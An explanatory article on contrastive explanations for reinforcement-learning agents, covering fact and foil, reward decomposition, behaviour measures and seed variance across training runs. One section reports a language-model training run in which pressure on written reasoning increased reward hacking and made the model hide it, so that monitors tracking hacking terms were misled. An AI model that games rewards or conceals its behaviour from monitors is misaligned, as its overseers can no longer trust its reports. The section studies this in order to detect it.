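# Contrastive explanations for reinforcement-learning agents: comparing behaviour across training runs, episodes and metrics

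## What it means to explain an agent by contrast

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and learns to collect more reward. Engineers have used this method to train agents that play games, steer simulated cars and control robots, and they also use it to train language models. The trained agent is usually a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers, and no one can simply read the reasons for a choice from them. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for ways to supply those reasons. A contrastive explanation gives the reason why an agent did one thing and not another, or why one version of an agent behaves differently from another version.

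### A driving agent

The basic terms are easiest to learn on a small case. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, train a simulated car on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead of it. The state is the whole situation on the road at one moment. The car receives only part of it, an observation, which holds the positions and speeds of the car itself and of the four nearest vehicles ahead. At each time step the car takes one of five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The simulator then computes a reward:

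$$r_t = -1\cdot[\text{collision}] + 0.4\,v_t + 0.1\,\ell_t$$

The bracket is 1 if the car has hit something and 0 otherwise. The speed term $v_t$ rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and the lane term $\ell_t$ rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost. A car at full speed in the rightmost lane therefore receives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the penalty for a collision equals the reward for two such steps.

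The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It usually gives each action a probability, so the same car in the same spot may slow down nine times out of ten and otherwise change lanes. One drive from start to end is an episode, and the recorded sequence of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones discounted: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. With a slow vehicle close ahead, speeding up should have a lower Q-value than slowing down, because the estimate accounts for the probable crash.

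A training run is one complete training process with fixed settings and one random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and the chance events of training. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during the run. The same terms apply to a language model, where the state is the text so far, an action is the next piece of text, and an episode is one task or conversation.

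"Comparing training episodes" can mean two things. The first is comparing individual episodes from one run, such as drive 137, which ended in a crash, and drive 138, which did not. If the same fixed policy produced both drives, they differ because of the traffic or the random sampling of actions. If training continued between them, the policy has changed as well. The second is comparing policies, taken from different runs or from different checkpoints of one run. A single drive from each policy is then only a sample of its behaviour.

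The usual record of a run is a curve of average return against training time, which is a poor guide to behaviour. In the highway run that Rachum and colleagues describe, the car spent the first million time steps learning to slow down and keep to the right, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By 4 million steps it kept right more often and survival had reached 0.85. After that it learned to speed up. It hit other vehicles more often, but the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties, so the return kept improving while the car became more dangerous.

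Equal returns can also hide different behaviour. Under the formula above, a car earns 0.3 per step whether it holds 25 metres per second in the rightmost lane or 27.5 metres per second in the leftmost. Over a thousand drives without a collision, the two cars' averages would be the same.

### Fact and foil

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is a review that brought much of the work on explanation in philosophy and psychology to AI. It emphasises the finding that when people ask why an event P happened, they usually want to know why P happened rather than some Q, typically the thing they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil.

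Lipton also proposed a test for a good answer, the Difference Condition. It requires that an explanation of why P rather than Q cite a cause that is present in the history of P and absent from the history of Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of Smith, who contracts paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis, and Jones, who does not. If only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains the contrast. If both had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but something else must explain why Smith and not Jones developed paresis.

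David Lewis had proposed a rival account, in which an explanation cites a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that this condition is too weak. If Smith and Jones both have syphilis but only Smith has paresis, Smith's syphilis passes Lewis's test because it would not have caused paresis in Jones, yet it does not explain the difference between them. The same mistake can occur when comparing agents. Run A's reward function helped cause the speeding in run A and had no part in run B, but if run B used an identical reward function, citing it does not explain why only run A produced an agent that speeds.

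A good answer depends on what the foil's history lacks, so changing the foil changes the answer. Suppose the fully trained highway car speeds up behind another vehicle and hits it. If we ask why it crashed when the checkpoint from 4 million steps would probably have got through, the answer is that the agent has since learned to drive faster, because the added reward for speed outweighs the penalty for the added collisions. If we instead ask why the car crashed on this drive and not on the previous one, its habit of driving fast can't explain the difference, because the same policy drove both times. The cause must be something that differed on the road, perhaps a vehicle that pulled in ahead.

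People often leave the foil unspoken. "Why did the car brake?" may mean "rather than change lanes" or "rather than brake sooner". Reading it as "rather than not brake" doesn't help, because answering that question amounts to listing every cause of the braking, as Miller reports from Lipton. So the explainer has to find out or infer what the person expected. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) criticises existing techniques for commonly using the alternative outcome closest to the model's decision as the foil, regardless of what the person had in mind.

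An explanation can be shorter once the foil is known. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of small creatures. Fully explaining why it labels a picture a beetle means covering legs, eyes, wings and stinger, but explaining why it chose beetle rather than spider only requires mentioning the six legs. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) measures this reduction in length for agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which are not reinforcement learners. In an example about coffee, the full explanation has six elements and the contrastive one has two. Across 1,000 generated test cases, the reduction was clearest when the full explanation had more than ten elements. These results concern only length, and user studies are needed to test whether contrast helps people. The reduction also disappears if the explainer prints two complete explanations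 and leaves the reader to find the difference.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that not all explanations are contrastive, because some why-questions have no implicit foil. A curious person may want to know how something came about, and then needs the unbroken chain of causes. In their view, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, as a misbehaving agent usually surprises its developer.

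The method also requires fact and foil to have largely similar histories, because otherwise no single difference will stand out. Two checkpoints taken 100,000 steps apart share nearly everything, whereas two agents from different teams, with different algorithms and simulators, share very little. Lipton likens contrastive explanation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which is in effect the controlled experiment. Training runs suit that method unusually well because an engineer can repeat a run with one setting changed. But Lipton concedes that real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and in reinforcement learning the random seed is nearly always a second difference. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats similar behaviour across independent runs of one algorithm on one task as a separate goal from high return, because high return does not guarantee it.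 One run per setting is therefore weak evidence that the setting caused a difference in behaviour.

### The foils available for an agent

Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between two properties of one object, between two objects, and between one object at two different times. For an agent, these contrasts compare the action it took with another action, its policy with another policy, and its current checkpoint with an earlier one. Practical work adds a few more kinds of contrast.

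| Foil | Example question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Another action | Why did the car slow down here and not change lanes? | The state, plus Q-values for both actions, a causal model of the environment, or a simulator that can restart from that state |
| Another policy | Why does car A keep right where car B overtakes? | Both policies and a common set of states in which to query them |
| An earlier checkpoint | Why does the car crash more often now than at 4 million steps? | Saved checkpoints and the training records between them |
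| A run with other settings | Why does the car tailgate under this reward but not under a heavier collision penalty? | Both sets of settings and policies, with several seeds for each |
| Another episode | Why did this drive end in a crash and the last one not? | Both trajectories, including the starting conditions, and the policy behind each |
| Another metric | Why did the return go up while survival went down? | Both metrics for the same checkpoints, and the reward split into its parts |

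An action the agent didn't take is an awkward foil because its consequences never happened. Lipton admits that the difference model works smoothly only with two actual cases, and remarks that the experiment we would like to run compares a case with itself. A simulator allows something close to this, because we can return the car to the same state, force the other action and watch what happens. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a method that runs the actual policy and an alternative from the same state for a fixed number of steps and compares where they lead. The review also covers methods that don't need replay, which matter more on a real road, where replay is impossible. One traces the effects of both actions through a hand-built causal model. Another compares Q-values for each component of the reward, which requires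 an agent that learned those components separately.

A foil of this kind can be a described way of behaving as well as a single action, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025). The added difficulty is turning a word such as "cautiously" into numerical changes to the agent's actions.

When the foil is another policy, a checkpoint or another run, both sides exist, so an analyst can query each as often as needed. The main work is deciding which states to compare. Two competent drivers act alike on most stretches of road, so the comparison focuses on disagreement states, in which the policies choose different actions. A contrast between metrics requires a second metric besides the return, such as a behaviour measure, which scores how strongly a policy shows a chosen behaviour.

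### Counterfactual, local and global explanations

Writers on explanation use "counterfactual" to mean several things. Miller uses it only for the imagined case in which a cause did not occur, and calls the outcome that did not occur the "foil". In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would change the output. A common example, which Gajcin and Dusparic also give, is telling a rejected loan applicant what to change to get the loan. An agent's input is a state, so *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) defines the counterfactual as a similar state in which the agent would act differently.

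On the highway, "had the vehicle ahead been further off, the car would have sped up" is a counterfactual explanation, because it supposes a different state. A contrastive explanation compares actions in the same state, as in "the car slowed down rather than sped up because speeding up would probably have ended in a collision". The two are often used together. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, produces a contrastive explanation by comparing a counterfactual with the actual facts. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* points out that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs, since any change of output leads to the one remaining alternative. The highway car has five actions, so a change of state that stops it from slowing down may not make it change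 lanes.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for a single decision, while a global one accounts for the policy's overall behaviour. An image classifier treats each image separately, so a local explanation can refer to that image alone. An agent's decisions are linked over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) stresses that an agent reaches a state only because of its previous action. A driving agent may brake because of a lane change ten seconds earlier or an upcoming exit.

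Explanations of single decisions and explanations of whole policies can both miss some patterns. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it answers one query in ten with *The Final Countdown*. No single choice of the song needs explaining, because the song is fine, and a global account of the recommender would make the fault hard to find among everything it does properly. A useful explanation would address the tendency that recurs across episodes, and contrasts between policies usually concern such tendencies.

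Researchers have done little work at that level. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024, counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Only two of the works compare one policy with another. One identifies states where the policies differ in performance, and the other identifies states where they differ in preference. Rachum and colleagues pool three earlier classifications and find 17 works on how a policy came to be as it is, compared with 192 on the policy itself and 105 on single actions.

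## Choosing the metric on which to compare

Two engineers can watch the same pair of checkpoints and disagree about whether the newer one drives more aggressively. To settle it, they need a metric they can compute for both, and their choice of metric limits what they can find. The reward is the natural first candidate because it is already defined as a number, often a sum of several terms.

### Splitting the reward into its parts

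In some state, a driving agent with a much heavier collision penalty than the highway car's might have a Q-value of 12 for moving right into a gap and 9 for slowing down, so it would move right. The difference of 3 is the size of its preference. We can't tell from that difference whether the advantage comes from speed, lane position or a lower risk of crashing, because each Q-value adds all of these together.

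Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart. Their agents learn a separate Q-value for each reward component $c$, which estimates the return from that component alone. The ordinary Q-value is the total:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{c} Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

This holds because the return is a sum over time of rewards that are themselves sums, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the same for a weighted sum. The highway reward is a weighted sum, so its overall Q-value is 0.4 times the Q-value for speed, plus 0.1 times the Q-value for lane position, minus the Q-value for collisions.

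Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$ by subtracting the Q-values of $b$ from those of $a$ component by component, $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,b)$. Component $c$ is a reason for $a$ if $\Delta_c$ is positive and for $b$ if it is negative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows non-experts the component Q-values as a row of bars for each action.

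Three bars are easy to read, but the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten components. For such cases Juozapaitis and colleagues define the minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two short lists. The first step is to add up everything that counts against $a$:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

The positive list is the smallest set of positive reasons whose sum exceeds $d$. Adding the positive reasons from largest to smallest until the total exceeds $d$ produces this set.

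Suppose moving right beats slowing down by 5 on speed and by 2 on lane position, but loses by 4 on collision risk. Then $d=4$. Speed alone contributes more than this, so the positive list includes speed but not lane position. The explanation is that the car moved right rather than slowing down because the speed it expects to gain outweighs the added risk of a collision.

The negative list shows why the agent needed every reason on the positive list. It is the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size exceeds $v$, the sum of the positive list without its smallest reason. In the example, the positive list has one member, so $v=0$ and the negative list contains only the collision risk.

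The saving is easier to see with more components. If the differences are +6, +3, +1, −5, −2 and −0.5, the disadvantages sum to 7.5, so the 6 alone doesn't outweigh them but 6 + 3 does. Without the 3, the selected advantages total only 6, and the 5 and the 2 are both needed to exceed that. The explanation therefore includes four of the six numbers. Sometimes no component can be left out. If the speed advantage in the driving example were 3 instead of 5, the car would need both speed and lane position to outweigh the 4, and the explanation would be as long as the full set of bars.

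The components need careful reading when one event affects several of them. In the highway simulator, which Rachum and colleagues call HighJax, a collision ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that could otherwise have held top speed in the rightmost lane indefinitely would have collected about 40 from the speed term and 10 from the lane term. A crash lowers its return by 1 through the collision component and by about 50 through the other two. A chart can therefore show a small bar for collisions and a large one for speed, even when the speed difference comes mostly from crashes.

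The bars can also be wrong, depending on how the agent learned them. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules on Cliffworld, a small grid that contains cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. Under one existing rule, HRA, each component's Q-value is calculated as if the agent will then do whatever is best for that component alone. The agent trained this way reached the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until the episode ran out. Moving up would have taken the treasure and ended the episode. The agent stayed because the gold Q-value for any other move was based on going back for the gold in the cliffs, while the treasure Q-value was based on still taking the treasure, and no single policy matched both assumptions.

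A second rule, drSARSA, learns the value of the policy the agent follows in training, which includes random exploratory moves, so its values don't describe the agent when it is later run without those moves. The rule Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, drQ, first finds the action with the best total value and then updates every component assuming the agent will take it. They prove that when the agent stores its values in a table, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. In Cliffworld, which is small enough to compute the true values exactly, neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned values very close to the true ones, while HRA's values remained far from them.

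In the second test, Lunar Lander, the agent had to land a simulated rocket, and its reward had eight components. Four of these were shaping rewards, which engineers add to guide learning and which have no importance of their own, such as a reward for being closer to the landing pad. The drQ agent landed safely and consistently. Yet close to the pad, where the danger of crashing ought to have mattered most, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine rather than doing nothing consisted of the shaping rewards for velocity and distance. The crash penalty hardly contributed, and the researchers found the same at most other decision points. A landing record would not have revealed this. The decomposition also exposed a bug in the HRA agent, which had learned large positive Q-values for components that can only be penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to small errors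 that the optimiser introduced early in training and that later updates amplified. The method's inventors found both faults themselves, on small problems, so the cases are better evidence that an expert can find faults this way than that one usually will.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further divides each component by the time step at which the agent expects to receive it. Overtaking now and waiting ten seconds for a bigger gap may have the same expected total from the speed term, but the agent collects it earlier by overtaking now.

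The differences above compare two actions under one policy. To compare two checkpoints, an analyst can compute the same differences under each. Suppose that for moving right against slowing down, the collision entry stays at −4 while the speed entry grows from 1 to 5. The preference then flips to moving right because the expected gain in speed is larger for the same collision risk. This comparison doesn't require checkpoints that learned separate reward components in training. Anyone with the simulator can force each action, let the policy continue driving, and average the total for each component over many repeats.

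### Measuring a behaviour

Reward components cover only what the engineers put into the reward. Rachum and colleagues mention warehouse robots that "play chicken", approaching each other at high speed and turning away at the last moment. Three such robots once collided and started a fire. A reward for delivering groceries quickly may have no term for playing chicken, in which case a chart of the reward's components would have no bar for it.

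Their answer is the behaviour measure, which they define as any function from policies to real numbers:

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and a larger $m(\pi)$ means that the policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour more strongly. They take the idea from evolutionary computation, where researchers describe each policy by what it does so that they can search for varied ones. Their notion of behaviour comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom being a smoker meant being likely to smoke in certain conditions. They derive four properties from Ryle. A behaviour is action-based, meaning that it consists of actions the agent tends to choose. It is recurring, so it appears across episodes. It is graded, so a policy can show it weakly or strongly. It is also scoped, so it concerns only some states or some kinds of action. Playing chicken has all four properties because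 the robot speeds up on many separate occasions, to a greater or lesser degree, and only when something is in its path.

In practice each of their examples is an average over a fixed set of observations $\mathcal D$ that the analyst collects beforehand:

| Behaviour | Observations | What the analyst averages |
|---|---|---|
| Tailgating by a car | Moments when a vehicle is close ahead | 1 minus the probability of slowing down |
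| Reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Past rounds of play | The probability of copying the opponent's last move |
| Sycophancy in a language model | A set of prompts | The probability of answering "You're right to push back" |
| Jerkiness in a robot | Pairs of consecutive observations | The squared change in the robot's average action |

If the car slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three close-range observations, its tailgating score is the average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which is 0.4. But a car that always pulls out to overtake never slows down, so it gets the maximum score without ever following anyone closely. The sycophancy measure, in contrast, can miss sycophancy, because a model can flatter the user in many other phrases. Rachum and colleagues accept that a complex domain will have many overlapping measures of what people regard as one behaviour. An analyst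 can at least compute two or three of them and check whether the same policy scores higher on each.

Taken literally, the definition also includes average return and crash rate, since a policy and its environment together determine both. Rachum and colleagues recommend a narrower set of measures, those that depend only on the probabilities the policy gives to its actions and not on what happens afterwards. Such a measure needs no new drives, so it takes little compute to calculate for hundreds of checkpoints and adds no noise from traffic. It is also differentiable, so an analyst can calculate how a small change to each weight in the network would raise or lower it, and then look for the training data that pushed it up. However, the measure does not capture consequences. A car can score high for risky lane changes and still have few crashes if it rarely gets into the situations on the list.

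### Contrasts as numbers

The question "why P rather than Q?" fits this scheme in two forms. One contrasts two observations and keeps the action fixed:

$$m(\pi)=\pi(a\mid o_P)-\pi(a\mid o_Q)$$

If the car slows down with probability 0.9 when the vehicle ahead is 10 metres away and 0.2 when it is 50 metres away, the measure is 0.7, and the question becomes why distance makes that much difference. The other form contrasts two actions in a single observation:

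$$m(\pi)=\pi(a_P\mid o)-\pi(a_Q\mid o)$$

Suppose there is a slow vehicle ahead, and let $a_P$ be moving left to overtake and $a_Q$ be slowing down. An early checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, so the measure is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A late checkpoint gives 0.6 and 0.1, so it is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The preference has reversed, and the measure has changed by 0.8. This change combines a contrast between actions with a contrast between policies. Half of it comes from overtaking becoming more likely and half from slowing down becoming less likely. The four probabilities are worth keeping, because the late checkpoint would also score 0.5 if it overtook with probability 0.5 and never slowed down. A score of zero is ambiguous too, because the car could split evenly between the two actions or nearly always do something else.

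Rachum and colleagues apply the general idea to their highway run, in which the car first learned to survive and then traded some of its safety for speed. They slowed the training down on purpose, by capping how far each update could move the policy, so that the stages would be visible. Then they defined a collision measure. From recorded drives they picked six observations in which the car's next action led to a crash two time steps later. In two of them the fatal action was moving left, in two moving right and in two speeding up. The measure averages the probability that a policy repeats the fatal action:

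$$m_c(\pi)=\tfrac13\Big(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal D^L}[\pi(\text{left}\mid o)]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal D^R}[\pi(\text{right}\mid o)]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal D^F}[\pi(\text{faster}\mid o)]\Big)$$

A checkpoint that averages 0.2 on the two left-turn scenes, 0.3 on the right-turn scenes and 0.7 on the acceleration scenes would score 0.4. Rachum and colleagues plot the measure over the whole training run, next to the breakdown of the return.

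The survival score and $m_c$ can diverge because survival depends both on how often a car gets into dangerous situations and on what it does there, whereas $m_c$ covers only what it does in six particular ones. A car that has learned to hang back may survive nearly every drive and still respond badly in all six scenes, because it hardly ever meets them. If survival falls between two checkpoints while $m_c$ stays flat, the car may be meeting danger more often, or it may be crashing in ways the six scenes don't include. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the scenes and that many other sets would express the same behaviour.

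They also leave implementing an explanation method to later work. The measure defines precisely what needs explaining, and they describe how existing methods might use it. One of these, SVERL-P, calculates how much each feature of the observation contributes to an agent's return by comparing versions of the policy that can and cannot use that feature. With $m$ in place of return, it would calculate how much the distance to the vehicle ahead contributes to tailgating. The computation needed for an exact result doubles with each added feature, which limits the method to about twenty features. Another method, COUNTERPOL, searches for the smallest change to a policy that brings its return to a target level, and could instead search for the smallest change that brings a behaviour down to a chosen level. Nobody has yet shown that these substitutions produce explanations people can use.

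### When the metric improves and the behaviour gets worse

A behaviour measure is still a single number, which can change for the wrong reason. A small Google training run, not part of any production model, is an unusually clear example. The run put direct pressure on a language model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses the run in a passage about reward hacks, which are ways of collecting the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

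During that run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so anyone who tracked only that metric would have concluded that reward hacking was going away.

In general terms, most metrics record a behaviour only when it leaves a certain trace. If $b$ is how often the behaviour occurs and $v$ is the share of occurrences that leave the trace, the metric reads

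$$M = b\cdot v$$

and a fall in $M$ can come from either factor. Google's figures allow a rough calculation, on the assumption that the 26% rise in suspicious solutions reflects an equal rise in hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and kept quiet about 11. By the end there were 126, of which it mentioned about 80 and kept quiet about 46. The openly mentioned hacks would have fallen by a tenth while the total rose by a quarter and the silent ones quadrupled. The count of hacking-related words fell much further than that, so it was an even worse guide.

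The same formula applies to any two policies. If both score 20 on $M$, one may show the behaviour 20 times and leave a trace every time, while the other shows it 40 times and leaves a trace half the time. Comparing them on $M$ is fair only if $v$ is about equal for both. Training against $M$ is especially likely to make $v$ unequal, since lowering $v$ reduces $M$ as much as lowering $b$ does and may be easier.

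One precaution is to keep the metric out of training. According to Google's report, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Another precaution is to pair the metric with a second one that relies on a different trace. In this case the solutions revealed the hack, because a hack that the model never mentions still has to appear in the work it submits.

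Google also had a comparable run from after it had hidden the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop, though with small runs some of the gap could be due to chance differences between seeds.

### Choosing the situations to test

Measures like those Rachum and colleagues propose avoid this trap as long as nobody trains on them, because they use the policy's action probabilities directly. Their weakness is that they depend on a fixed set of observations. An analyst can take these from the drives of a reference policy, from stored training data or from hand-built scenes, and each choice favours some policies over others. Rachum and colleagues use overtaking to show three ways the choice can go wrong.

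Two policies may do the same thing at different moments. For example, both may overtake a slow vehicle, but one pulls out when the vehicle is 20 metres ahead and the other waits until 10 metres. If the analyst measures the probability of moving left at 20 metres, the second policy will seem to hardly ever overtake. Averaging over a range of distances helps in this simple case, but real roads vary in too many ways to list. Rachum and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques that learn to group states by how the agent behaves in them and where they lead, so that "about to overtake" becomes one category whatever the distance. They also point to work on searching for diverse policies, which has produced descriptions of behaviour that still work when trajectories vary.

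A policy may also never encounter a given fixed observation. Training corrects a policy only in the situations it encounters, so its action probabilities elsewhere can be arbitrary. A car that always keeps right may assign a high probability to swerving when placed in the leftmost lane at top speed. The measure would count that swerve even though the car never makes it when driving. The risk grows with the number of policies, because following a behaviour through hundreds of checkpoints requires observations that all of them encounter. The six collision scenes come from several points in training, and the earliest checkpoints may never have encountered similar positions.

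For this problem, Rachum and colleagues point to DICE, a family of estimators for how often a policy encounters a situation relative to how often the stored data contain it. If a situation makes up 10% of the data but only 1% of what the policy encounters, the ratio is 0.1, and the analyst can use it to scale down that situation's weight. A related technique calculates the worst value the measure could take if the mix of situations shifted within set limits. However, reweighting can't supply situations that are missing from the data. And if each policy gets its own weights, a difference in score again reflects both what the policies do and which situations they reach. To compare only what they do, the analyst has to restrict the comparison to situations that both policies reach.

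Overtaking also takes several actions: the car moves left, speeds up and moves back to the right. A measure that covers only the first step would score a car that pulls out and stays there as highly as one that overtakes. Averaging the probabilities of the three steps doesn't solve this, because a policy with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6 although it never completes the manoeuvre. Multiplying them gives 0, which is closer to the truth, but it also penalises a car that pauses between steps and then carries on. Rachum and colleagues propose treating each step as an "option", a short sub-policy with its own start and end, and combining the options with temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "first this, then eventually that". If the steps aren't known in advance, an algorithm called PRISE can look for them by repeatedly merging actions that often occur together.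 Rachum and colleagues expect measures built from these parts to be far more complex than the simple averages they demonstrate, and they have not tried any on the highway car.

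## Comparing training runs, checkpoints and episodes side by side

Two policies almost never get exactly the same score on a metric, and the gap between them often would not persist if both training runs were repeated. An analyst needs to check whether it would before asking why policy A scores higher than policy B.

### Checking that a difference exceeds chance

Suppose a team trains an agent with two learning rates, A and B. The learning rate controls how far each update changes the network. The team does five runs with each, changes only the random seed from run to run, and records these final returns:

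| Learning rate | Final returns | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62, 70, 75, 81, 92 | 76 |
| B | 58, 66, 79, 84, 88 | 75 |

The means are one point apart. With a single run of each, the team might have got 92 for A and 58 for B and concluded that A was far better. It was just as likely to get 62 for A and 88 for B and conclude the opposite.

A simple summary that uses all ten runs is the probability that a run of A beats a run of B. To estimate it, compare every run of A with every run of B and count the wins, with half a point for a tie:

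$$\hat P(A>B)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbb 1[a_i>b_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[a_i=b_j]\Big)$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of runs. The 62 beats one run of B, the 70 and the 75 beat two each, the 81 beats three and the 92 beats all five. That makes 13 wins in 25 pairs, or 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. With only five runs on each side, chance alone can change this count a lot. Under the Mann-Whitney test, a standard test for such counts, A would have to win at least 23 of the 25 pairs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

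The count ignores how large each win is, so it helps to put an interval around the difference in means as well. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws five values at random from A's five returns, putting each back before drawing the next, then does the same for B and subtracts one mean from the other. This is repeated several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. For these runs it is about −12 to +14, so the data are compatible with either learning rate being much better. Even this is somewhat too narrow, because with five runs the bootstrap can only reuse five values. An ordinary t-interval, which allows for the small sample, gives 1 ± 17.5. With returns this scattered, narrowing the interval to ±10 would take about a dozen runs per learning rate, and ±1 would take more than a thousand.

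Extra test episodes don't solve the problem. If the team tests each of its ten agents for a thousand more episodes, it will know each agent's return very precisely but will still have only five agents per learning rate.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) gives a clear example from language models. Mendi and Bent trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to follow a group conversation, reason in writing, and then either speak or stay silent. One reward was given only for correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the written reasoning, which was meant to make that reasoning a more faithful account of the choice.

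To measure the dependence, they compared two ways of disturbing the reasoning. Before any of this training, replacing the model's reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3% of its decisions. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7%. The difference, 0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that the first half of the real reasoning preserves decisions that filler does not. Mendi and Bent then trained three runs with each reward:

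| Seed | Gap with accuracy reward | Gap with added bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |
| Mean | +0.029 | +0.084 |

Training only with seed 2 would have shown a large benefit from the bonus, and training only with seed 3 would have shown some harm. The difference between the means is 0.056, smaller than the 0.18 range across the three accuracy runs.

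Significance tests on single runs did not reveal this. The gap was statistically significant in all six runs, including the negative one, where p was 0.0015. Those tests treat the test conversations as the sample, so they can show that one trained model depends on its reasoning, but not that a reward tends to produce such models. Mendi and Bent therefore argue that comparisons between rewards should count training runs, not test items. Three runs per reward can't rule out a modest benefit from the bonus, since the gap was positive in all three bonus runs. But none of the six runs reached the model's pre-training gap of 0.126.

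Many researchers don't check how much results vary across repeated runs. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, all from well-ranked venues or frequently cited. Of these, 38 neither repeated runs nor analysed variance, and another 6 did so only partially. *SoK* recommends at least 5 runs per setting, and preferably 20 or 50.

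Even 20 runs can leave a sizeable difference uncertain. In one of their own experiments, McFadden and colleagues redesigned the state of an agent that looks for security holes in web applications, so that it could distinguish situations that had previously looked identical. Over 20 runs, the average share of holes it found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. They call the improvement significant, but the 95% intervals (59.4 to 90.9 and 76.7 to 94.0) imply an interval of roughly −7 to +27 points for the difference, which includes zero. There is better evidence that the redesign made the agent more reliable, because its interval is little more than half as wide as the original's. Twenty runs are feasible in a small simulator but seldom for a large language model, so comparisons between language-model runs will usually rest on a handful of seeds.

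All of this applies equally to a behaviour measure or a crash rate. It applies less to a question about two particular checkpoints, such as why the car now on the test track brakes later than last month's. In that case the two policies are fixed, and the sample is the set of episodes the analyst tests them on.

### Which checkpoint stands for the run

Each run contributes one number to these calculations, and someone has to choose which checkpoint it comes from. The choice matters because performance in reinforcement learning often falls as well as rises during training. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) identifies three selection rules in widely used software. Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy by default. Sample Factory and RL Games keep the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, but those episodes may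 come from several successive policies, so the average doesn't describe any one of them. The third rule is to pause training at intervals, test the current policy on separate validation episodes and keep the best, which requires extra computation.

They measure how far a run has slipped from its best point as follows:

$$\text{slip}=\frac{G_{\text{best}}-G_{\text{last}}}{G_{\text{best}}-\min(G_{\text{last}},\,G_{\text{mean}})}$$

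Here $G_{\text{last}}$ is the average return of the latest policy, $G_{\text{best}}$ is that of the best policy so far and $G_{\text{mean}}$ is the mean over all policies so far. If four successive checkpoints have returns of 40, 60, 90 and 70, the best is 90 and the average is 65. The slip is (90 − 70)/(90 − 65) = 0.8, so the last checkpoint has lost four fifths of the best one's lead over the average. A slip of 0 means the latest policy is the best so far, and 1 means its return equals the average.

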